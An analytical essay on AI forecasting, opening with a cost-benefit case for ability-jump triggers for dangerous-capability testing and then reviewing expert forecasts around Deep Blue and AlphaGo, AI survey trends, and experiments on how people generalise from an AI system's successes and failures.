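Mythos Preview is the best argument for a rule that requires testing all dangerous abilities after a large jump in any ability. Its hacking ability apparently came from general gains, so a jump in coding or reasoning would have been a useful warning. Such a rule would also take effect earlier than one tied to public release, since Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Fixing the rule in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide shortly before a launch that a test is unnecessary.

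Thorough tests are slow, however, and triggering them frequently could lower their quality. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability).

A jump is also hard to define. Anthropic found that its models improved at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where it split the trend. A trigger set at three times the earlier rate would have fired for some splits and not for others.

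Responding to a false alarm can cost far more than running the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a trigger fires 20 times a year and one of the 20 systems has the dangerous ability, a rate of 5%. Running the imperfect test on all of them costs 40 units. The test catches the dangerous system 80% of the time, which is worth 40 units on average, but it produces about two false alarms, which cost 19 units. The rule loses 19 units a year because the 5% rate is below the 7.3% break-even rate.

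Running a quick automated test first can make the same trigger worthwhile. Suppose this test costs 0.2 units, catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the full test. Only about five of the 20 systems then need the full test. The benefit falls from 40 units to 36, but the total cost falls from 59 to about 17, so the rule yields a net gain of 19 units a year. OpenAI similarly describes some of its tests as able to help rule out an ability but not establish it.

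The gain depends on how often the two tests make the same mistakes. If the quick test misses only systems that the full test also misses, the pair does better than this calculation suggests. If both tests wrongly flag the same safe systems, the full test removes fewer false alarms, and up to two a year remain. An evaluator can reduce that overlap by using a different kind of evidence at each stage, such as automated tasks first and human experts second.

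## How expert forecasts responded to game-playing victories

Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Experts had recorded forecasts before both matches, so we can check how well they predicted the victories and how much they then revised their expectations of AI in general.

### Forecasts for chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In January 1988 a reporter asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," Kasparov replied, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990).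 Their program, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later in 1988.

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would reach world-champion level. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), gives the mean estimate as 2005, excluding those who answered "never", and the median as about 2000. David Levy, who published the estimates with Monty Newborn, had earlier extended a graph of programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985, and the line reached champion level in 1994. Levy's own estimate was 2014.

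Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the poll but had moved his estimate to 2010–2020 by 1993. He had spent years working on how a program should judge a kind of advanced pawn that can either win the game or be lost. The problem was hard, but it didn't stop IBM's Deep Blue from winning four years later. Simon later admitted a related mistake, saying he had not foreseen that brute-force calculation would bring computers level with people.

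Deep Blue could examine about 100 million moves a second when it first played Kasparov in February 1996. Most experts still favoured the champion (New England News Collaborative, 2026). Kasparov lost the first game but won the match. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

A win in one six-game match is weaker evidence than a long record of results. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players but did not rank it above Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating. Choosing 1997 or 2006 as the date machines surpassed the best humans changes which forecasts look accurate.

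| Forecast | Predicted year | Compared with the 1997 match | Compared with the 2006 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | 1967 | 30 years early | 39 years early |
| Levy's trend line, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Median of the 1989 poll | about 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| Mean of the 1989 poll | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| Levy's own estimate, 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
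| Hyatt, 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4–14 years late |

The trend line was no closer than the median expert even by the 1997 date, and by the 2006 date it was much worse.

### Hofstadter's revision

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. In a February 1996 article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought." He now believed that a program could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

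Hofstadter's 1979 view implied that a machine could not play champion-level chess without general intelligence. When a machine came close to that level, he had to conclude either that it was generally intelligent or that his view was wrong. Deep Blue's other abilities were easy to check, and Davis points out that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter was therefore right to drop his view instead of crediting Deep Blue with abilities it lacked.

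But if experts decide after every success that the task never needed intelligence, no success can raise their estimates. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the same article what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form. Hofstadter at least named the next test in advance, saying it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level.

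Davis argued that Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and finding Deep Blue's weaknesses. Davis added that the essential point would hold even if a later program overcame this human advantage. A claim that holds whether the human wins or loses can't help anyone decide how much to revise an estimate. The philosopher John Searle's position didn't depend on the result either. He held that intelligence required consciousness, so a chess program mattered no more than a pocket calculator.

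### Forecasts for Go

The claim that experts thought programs were ten years from beating the best human Go players comes from a few people, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, said in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) that many experts had not expected success within ten years.

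Others expected programs to surpass the best human Go players sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in programs' strength and predicted that this would happen in four years, which was one year too early. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most. Nobody had systematically polled experts about Go, so there is no way to know which view was typical.

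Yamashita's success is weak evidence that trend lines beat expert opinion. Bostrom also extrapolated a trend and arrived at a date about nine years later. Progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Picking the closest of many old forecasts also exaggerates its accuracy.

AlphaGo also had Google's money and computers behind it, while the programs that set the trend came from small teams. Running AlphaGo on more hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued at the time that this context should make the victory seem at least slightly less sudden. A forecaster who knew how much Google was about to spend would have had good reason to expect a jump in performance.

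### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. The match against Lee Sedol followed in March. Most of the surprise came in January, though people often treat the announcement and the March match as one event.

After DeepMind's Go program beat Fan Hui, the experts in Conn's article were already drawing conclusions about its method. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the techniques were general enough to apply beyond games. Bart Selman considered the combination of deep learning and search a bigger scientific advance than Deep Blue, and thought superhuman Go was quite likely within reach. Stuart Russell was more cautious because the best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

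By 8 March, the day before the first game against Lee Sedol, the forecasting website Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning the match, and Good Judgment Open, a similar site, gave it 65%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for a month. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had put the chance at only 20%. When others pointed to the 65% figure, Yudkowsky replied that it covered all users of the site, not just superforecasters.

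The difference matters because Bayes' rule limits how much anyone can learn from an expected result:

probability of a hypothesis after the result ≤ probability before / probability of the result

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years. If the forecaster thought AlphaGo had a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol, the win can raise the forecast to 15% at most, and only if AlphaGo was certain to win given that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years. If the forecaster thought AlphaGo had a 20% chance, the limit is 50%. Anyone who had already taken the January news into account therefore had little reason to change long-range forecasts much in March.

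### What Yudkowsky and his critics concluded

Yudkowsky drew his main conclusion in January, when he wrote that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was a sign that little time remained before human-level AI, and that Deep Blue had not been one. He didn't think AlphaGo itself was close to general intelligence. He argued that a fairly general learning method had performed far above the trend at Go, which suggested that human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed.

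Critics disputed both steps. Brundage suggested that much of the jump came from money and hardware, which would mean the method was not as far above the trend as it looked. Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist, thought the result should change forecasts very little because it was one more example of getting something complex to work. Others noted that an earlier survey of experts already had a median estimate of 2040 for human-level AI, so there was reason to put a lot of probability on it arriving before 2050 even without AlphaGo.

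The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how many separate tools general intelligence requires. They resumed the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo without learning from human games. Yudkowsky saw this as further evidence that one simple design could replace a great deal of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that together they had not come close to general intelligence. He therefore considered AlphaGo Zero weak evidence that general intelligence needs only a few such tools.

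Hanson has the stronger argument about AlphaGo's own abilities, and it was a fair reason to discount a single game. But he gives too little weight to how widely one method might apply. Later language models got their breadth mainly from training on text, which AlphaGo did not use. Developers then improved the models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, one of AlphaGo's methods. The win was therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning would be useful in later systems, but poor evidence about where their general ability would come from.

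### Surveys before and after AlphaGo

If AlphaGo had changed experts' minds about AI as a whole, surveys might show earlier dates for human-level AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine-learning researchers and received 352 replies in May and June 2016, within about 15 weeks of the Lee Sedol match.

The obvious comparison is with Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee summarise that survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and report their own from 2018. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated much of the 2016 survey in 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

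| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170 people, over 40% of them from groups focused on general AI | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2057 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 99% of paid human tasks, at least as well as a typical human | 2068 |
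| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

The forecast date moved 17 years later between 2012 and 2016, whereas a large response to AlphaGo would have moved it earlier. But Grace and colleagues deliberately used a more demanding definition, and the 2012 respondents who were especially interested in general AI had given the earliest dates. Without the changes in definition and respondents, the 2016 date might have fallen before or after 2040, so the comparison can't isolate AlphaGo's effect.

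Differences in how survey questions are worded could hide almost any effect of a game-playing victory on forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of AI doing every task better than people typically said 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years typically said 30%. Some respondents were instead asked about several occupations and then about the automation of all occupations. Their median date was 90 years away, although automating every occupation should be no harder than doing every task better than people.

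DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go between 2016 and 2019, but the forecast date hardly changed. It went from 2058 to 2060 when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way. The 2019 survey used a definition that was easier to satisfy than the 2016 one, so researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the 2016 respondents using the original definition. They matched 49 people, whose combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but this is the only one of these comparisons that follows the same people, and it shows no sign that game victories led them to predict earlier dates. Forecasts for some tasks did move much earlier. The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of progress in language models.

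### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing computer code. Levermore (2023) judged in February of that year that ten had happened, while the experts' forecasts had implied about nine.

Levermore gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. The forecasts would have scored worse if experts had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner (0.29) or 1.5 times later (about 0.27).

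The score is less informative about whether the experts could tell which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones should happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.216. Levermore's method probably makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were, because it rounds most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Even so, they got the overall pace about right but were much less successful at predicting which areas would advance.

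The table groups some of the milestones by type. The expected numbers come from drawing straight lines between the dates at which the median expert gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

| Type of milestone | Number asked about | Expected by early 2023 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Answering questions, writing essays and writing code | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |

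Researchers made these forecasts within months of AlphaGo's victory, but AI then progressed more slowly at games than they expected and faster at text and code. Poker was the only game milestone that AI reached by the predicted date. Anyone who inferred from AlphaGo that AI would master other games quickly and language much later was wrong about the order.

Part of the explanation is that several of the remaining game milestones required learning quickly, which AlphaGo could not do. AlphaGo had played perhaps 100 million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol had played in his life. One milestone required a program to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they had. Another allowed less than ten minutes of play on an unfamiliar game, and a third allowed 20 minutes on Atari games. AlphaGo's record was evidence of skill after enormous practice, but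 it provided little evidence about learning quickly.

Developers may also have lost interest in some tasks they could have achieved, because other work was more profitable. The experts were asked what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could score only what laboratories had publicly done. For example, experts had thought it 90% likely that a program would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but none had.

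Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, found a similar limit to extrapolating from games. He had extended the trend in AI scores on Atari games and correctly predicted that the median would reach 300–500% of a professional tester's score by the end of 2017. The best system reached 434%, though it used much more computing power than earlier ones, and the best result with comparable resources was 223%. He also predicted superhuman play on Montezuma's Revenge, an especially hard Atari game, and impressive progress in transfer between tasks, giving each a 70% chance, but neither happened. Extending the trend in median scores worked better than predicting success on a particularly hard game or in transfer between tasks.

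### The same survey six years later

In summer 2022 Katja Grace asked a new group of researchers when AI would reach the same milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares their answers with those given six years earlier. The predicted date for the median milestone had moved three years later, so researchers had partly just pushed their dates back as time passed. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

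ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, met five milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that the good results of 2016 were partly luck. If people guess "about six years" for anything that sounds moderately hard, they will look accurate when a milestone happens to take six years and badly wrong when it takes three months.

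Researchers revised their forecasts heavily in a few areas. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Even 2037 looks late given the research results AI systems have since produced. The revisions in mathematics went in the right direction, even though machines had not yet had a victory there as famous as AlphaGo's.

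### A benchmark record during a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a recent case unrelated to games. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

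On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts had expected the record to double about 1.2 times by December, but it had already doubled once. Their forecast for the year may well be too low, though they correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the next change. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a similar outcome for 2025, when forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

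The institute had also asked panellists in summer 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among people who answered both then and in the later survey, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

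None of this can be attributed to Mythos, because nine months of other news separated the two surveys and most panellists had probably answered the second one before METR published its result. Comparing those who answered before and after 8 May would not solve the problem, because people who answer a survey in its last few days may differ from those who answer at once.

The median expert on this panel also expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century. That is earlier than in the 2016 and 2019 surveys, but this panel's definition leaves out physical work, which may account for part of the difference.

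### Measuring the revision properly

A better study would start before a result whose date is known, such as a match or a scheduled model evaluation. Researchers would ask a fixed group of experts how likely each outcome is, and what they would then believe about other abilities. Suppose an expert gives a system a 65% chance of winning, and puts the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 12% if it wins and 8% if it loses. The expert's current forecast should then be

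0.65 × 12% + 0.35 × 8% = 10.6%

If the system wins and the expert then says 20%, the expert has raised the estimate much more than planned. There may be a good reason, such as an unexpected feature of the method, and the researchers should ask for it. If the expert says 10.6% again, the win has not changed the estimate, even though the expert had expected it to.

The questions put to experts should cover abilities that vary in how closely they resemble the winning skill. For a Go match, they might include chess, other tasks that software can score, and contract review. Experts should give separate answers for the system that played and for the field as a whole. A question about something unrelated, such as fusion power, would show whether the excitement had made them more optimistic about all technology.

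Other news can still arrive between the two rounds. To isolate the effect of one result, an evaluation group could show it, unpublished, to a random half of the panel and ask everyone the same questions on the same day. Any systematic difference between the halves would come from the result. This works for benchmark scores, which an evaluator can hold back for a week, but not for a public match.

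Such a study needs far more people than the 49 whom Zhang and colleagues could match. Suppose individual forecasts typically move up or down by 15 percentage points between rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points, researchers would need about 200 people in a before-and-after comparison, or nearly 400 in each half of a randomised one. With 49 people, they could reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more.

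The researchers should also include milestones that will be settled within a year or two, so that they can check whether the revisions improved the forecasts. If an expert goes from 10% to 30% on a milestone, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.49 if the milestone happens and rises from 0.01 to 0.09 if it doesn't. Averaged over many experts and milestones, the change in the Brier score would show whether experts revised by the right amount after the victory. None of the surveys since 2012 allow this test.

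## How the public generalises from an AI success

Most people who hear that an AI system has beaten every human at a task know nothing about its training or how its abilities correlate. They are used to judging other people, whose abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly do long division, so nobody bothers to check, but an AI system may solve the physics problem and get the division wrong.

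### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated again. The 16,347 questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from mathematics and law to puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

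In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs did not change people's estimates. This is often reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom gives little reason to expect correct arithmetic. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would cause a change, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The resulting 18,972 examples contain many more changes than random pairs would, so they can't be used to estimate how often people generalise in everyday life.

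BERT, a language model, can often predict which questions people connect. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that did not, it identified the pair that did 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the AI's answer was right did so 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised that to 69%. People's inferences thus follow regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

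BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failures. The average predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change minds, but the difference makes sense. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be a good one that gets 90% of questions right or a mediocre one that gets 50%, so they expect a 70% success rate. A right answer raises that expectation to 76%, while a wrong one lowers it to 57%.

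A superhuman record rests on many answers and should change people's minds more than one answer does. The survey doesn't measure how much more.

### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues explain why these inferences matter with an example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

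Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user wrongly concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model's success rate is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

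If a right answer gives the user 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one does c units of harm, the net benefit is 100 units from the first model and 200 − 100c from the second. The user is therefore worse off with the second model, the better one, when c is above 1.

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral Instruct 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used BERT to predict b, the probability that a person would give to a correct answer after seeing the model answer another question. Each question then earned the following credit:

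credit = b if the model was right, or α × (1 − b) if it was wrong

They divided the total credit by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 would mean full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. A larger α puts more weight on errors and represents a more cautious user. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model when they are more than 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 represents someone who needs to be 99% sure.

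| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% setting and worst at the 99% setting, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best. This is probably because GPT-4 gets more of the first questions right. People who see a right answer become more confident about the next question, even when GPT-4 will get it wrong.

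But the reversal is small. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, and that confidence is roughly 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated it from 500 pairs of questions and predicted beliefs, without watching anyone use the models. A user who insisted on being 99% sure would rarely rely on an answer they thought 63% likely to be right. The result is good evidence that people are too confident about a strong model's failures, but weak evidence that cautious users would have been better off with Alpaca.

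The failures could be surprising. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may fail on different questions.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People use how hard a task is for humans as one of the main clues to whether an AI system can do it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that questions hard for humans are also hard for an AI system. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of adults who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth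 of the problems at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not help predict its mistakes.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. On average, 911 people estimated that it had an 80% chance of solving a given problem, which was almost exactly right, but they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their estimates fell by 3.2 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the percentage of adults who failed a problem. When a separate group of 222 people made estimates for a randomly chosen human, their estimates fell by 6.6 points.

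Dreyfuss and Raux then showed people whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem, and asked them to revise their estimate of how it would do on a hard one. Success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy problem, and failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For ChatGPT, success on a hard problem was no more informative than success on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that part of the 13-point difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that people were making predictions about a hard problem, and another hard problem resembles it more than an easy one does.

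A newcomer has good reason to guess that problems that are harder for people are also harder for AI, and the guess might be right for some other system. It is more concerning if people keep the assumption after seeing evidence against it.

### Learning from sixty attempts

In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve a final ten easy problems and ten hard ones.

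The best choice was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI system for the hard ones, which would yield 14.4 right answers on average. Using the AI system for everything would yield 13.2, and using humans for everything would yield 10.1. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability can't make the best choice, because they conclude that an AI system that beats humans on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones.

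The researchers presented the system to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to others as a "black box" without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI system for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier round with 309 people, those given the black box were also less likely to use AI for everything, but they were not more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the difficulty more clearly and ran the experiment again. The black box also lowered people's general expectations of AI, though the effect remained after adjusting for this statistically. Even with Morgan, more than half the participants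 learned that the system was better at only one kind of problem. The habit seems to weaken with experience, at least when feedback is immediate and there are only two kinds of task.

### Errors that no human would make

The evidence from outside the laboratory is about failures. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally unhelpful, although one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. To illustrate, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but on topic, while a recommendation for baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

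One group of 451 current or expecting parents saw understandable mistakes by the chatbot Dewey, and another group of 454 saw strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group actually used the chatbot, about six (1.3%) of those who saw strange mistakes and 15 (3.3%) of the others.

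Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so parents who left because of one odd mistake may have given up a good source of advice. The same reasoning can make people too pessimistic about a system with a superhuman record. If they see it fail at something a child could do, they may conclude the record was a fluke or a trick.

### Newer experiments

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found a weaker effect of difficulty. In the experiment, people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but whether those errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. Difficulty did affect how well they expected the tool to perform, mainly among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI. Expectations and behaviour can therefore differ, and people familiar with AI's odd failures may be less likely to judge it as they would a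 person.

People may also generalise more widely after using an AI system repeatedly than after seeing one answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried their beliefs about a system's accuracy from one task to the next, apparently because they formed one overall impression of it. This need not conflict with the finding that, for most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one does not change people's beliefs about how the system will do on the other. Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas someone who uses the same assistant for many tasks has time to form a general opinion of it.

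*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 participants worked with an AI system on grammar, travel and questions about images, with ten trials of each. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. These statements are similar to the conditional forecasts that would make expert surveys more informative, and researchers can compare them with what participants believed after seeing the answers.

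People also expect AI systems to make human-like choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Mistaken expectations of AI can harm people's work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

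### Newspaper coverage of AI

None of these experiments involved a famous victory. Such a victory can affect three things that are easy to confuse: how much people talk about AI (attention), how hopeful or worried they are (mood), and what they expect AI to be able to do by a certain date (forecasts). Days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, South Korea's government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won in AI. The announcement is clear evidence of attention, but a government could decide to invest without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

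Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured attention to AI and the mood of its coverage in more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to May 2016. They found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate each for relevance, optimism and particular hopes and fears.

Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and began a sharp, lasting rise in late 2009. "Chess" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in 1995–1999, the period of Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov. Deep Blue's victory clearly affected the topics of AI journalism. But neither that victory nor AlphaGo's can have started the rise in coverage, which began twelve years after the first and more than six years before the second. Fast and Horvitz note that the rise followed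 advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting on AI's risks.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one throughout the thirty years, even as the amount of coverage rose and fell. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and fears about jobs rose sharply in the last years of the study. These categories are less reliable than the overall trend, because one rater's vote was enough to label a paragraph. In one check, about a fifth of the paragraphs labelled as being about military uses of AI did not belong in that category.

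The study contains no forecasts. A writer can be enthusiastic about AI and still expect progress to be slow, or can fear losing control of it next year or next century. Newspaper articles also reflect what journalists and editors find interesting, although worry about losing control rose similarly in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. The data end two months after the Lee Sedol match, too soon to show any lasting effect of AlphaGo.

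### Public and specialist forecasts in 2026

A survey that asks for dates comes closer to measuring forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at Anthropic, found that 39% of the US adults and 91% of the Anthropic staff it surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to the summary of the report in PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They therefore disagreed mainly about how fast its abilities would improve. The survey listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The groups' agreement about the present doesn't prove they were right, since the survey didn't test their opinions against AI systems' results.

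A Nobel-level discovery is also a poor measure of general ability, because a specialised system could make one, as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold suggests. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. Someone could reasonably expect such a discovery by 2030 and still expect AI to be unreliable at ordinary office work.

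The two samples differ in ways that probably widen the gap. PyTorchKR reports that 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The adults could answer "don't know", but the employees could only skip questions. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults said they didn't know, and the analysis excluded those answers. If we count the adults who answered "don't know" as not expecting the discovery, the 39% falls to between 31% and 34%.

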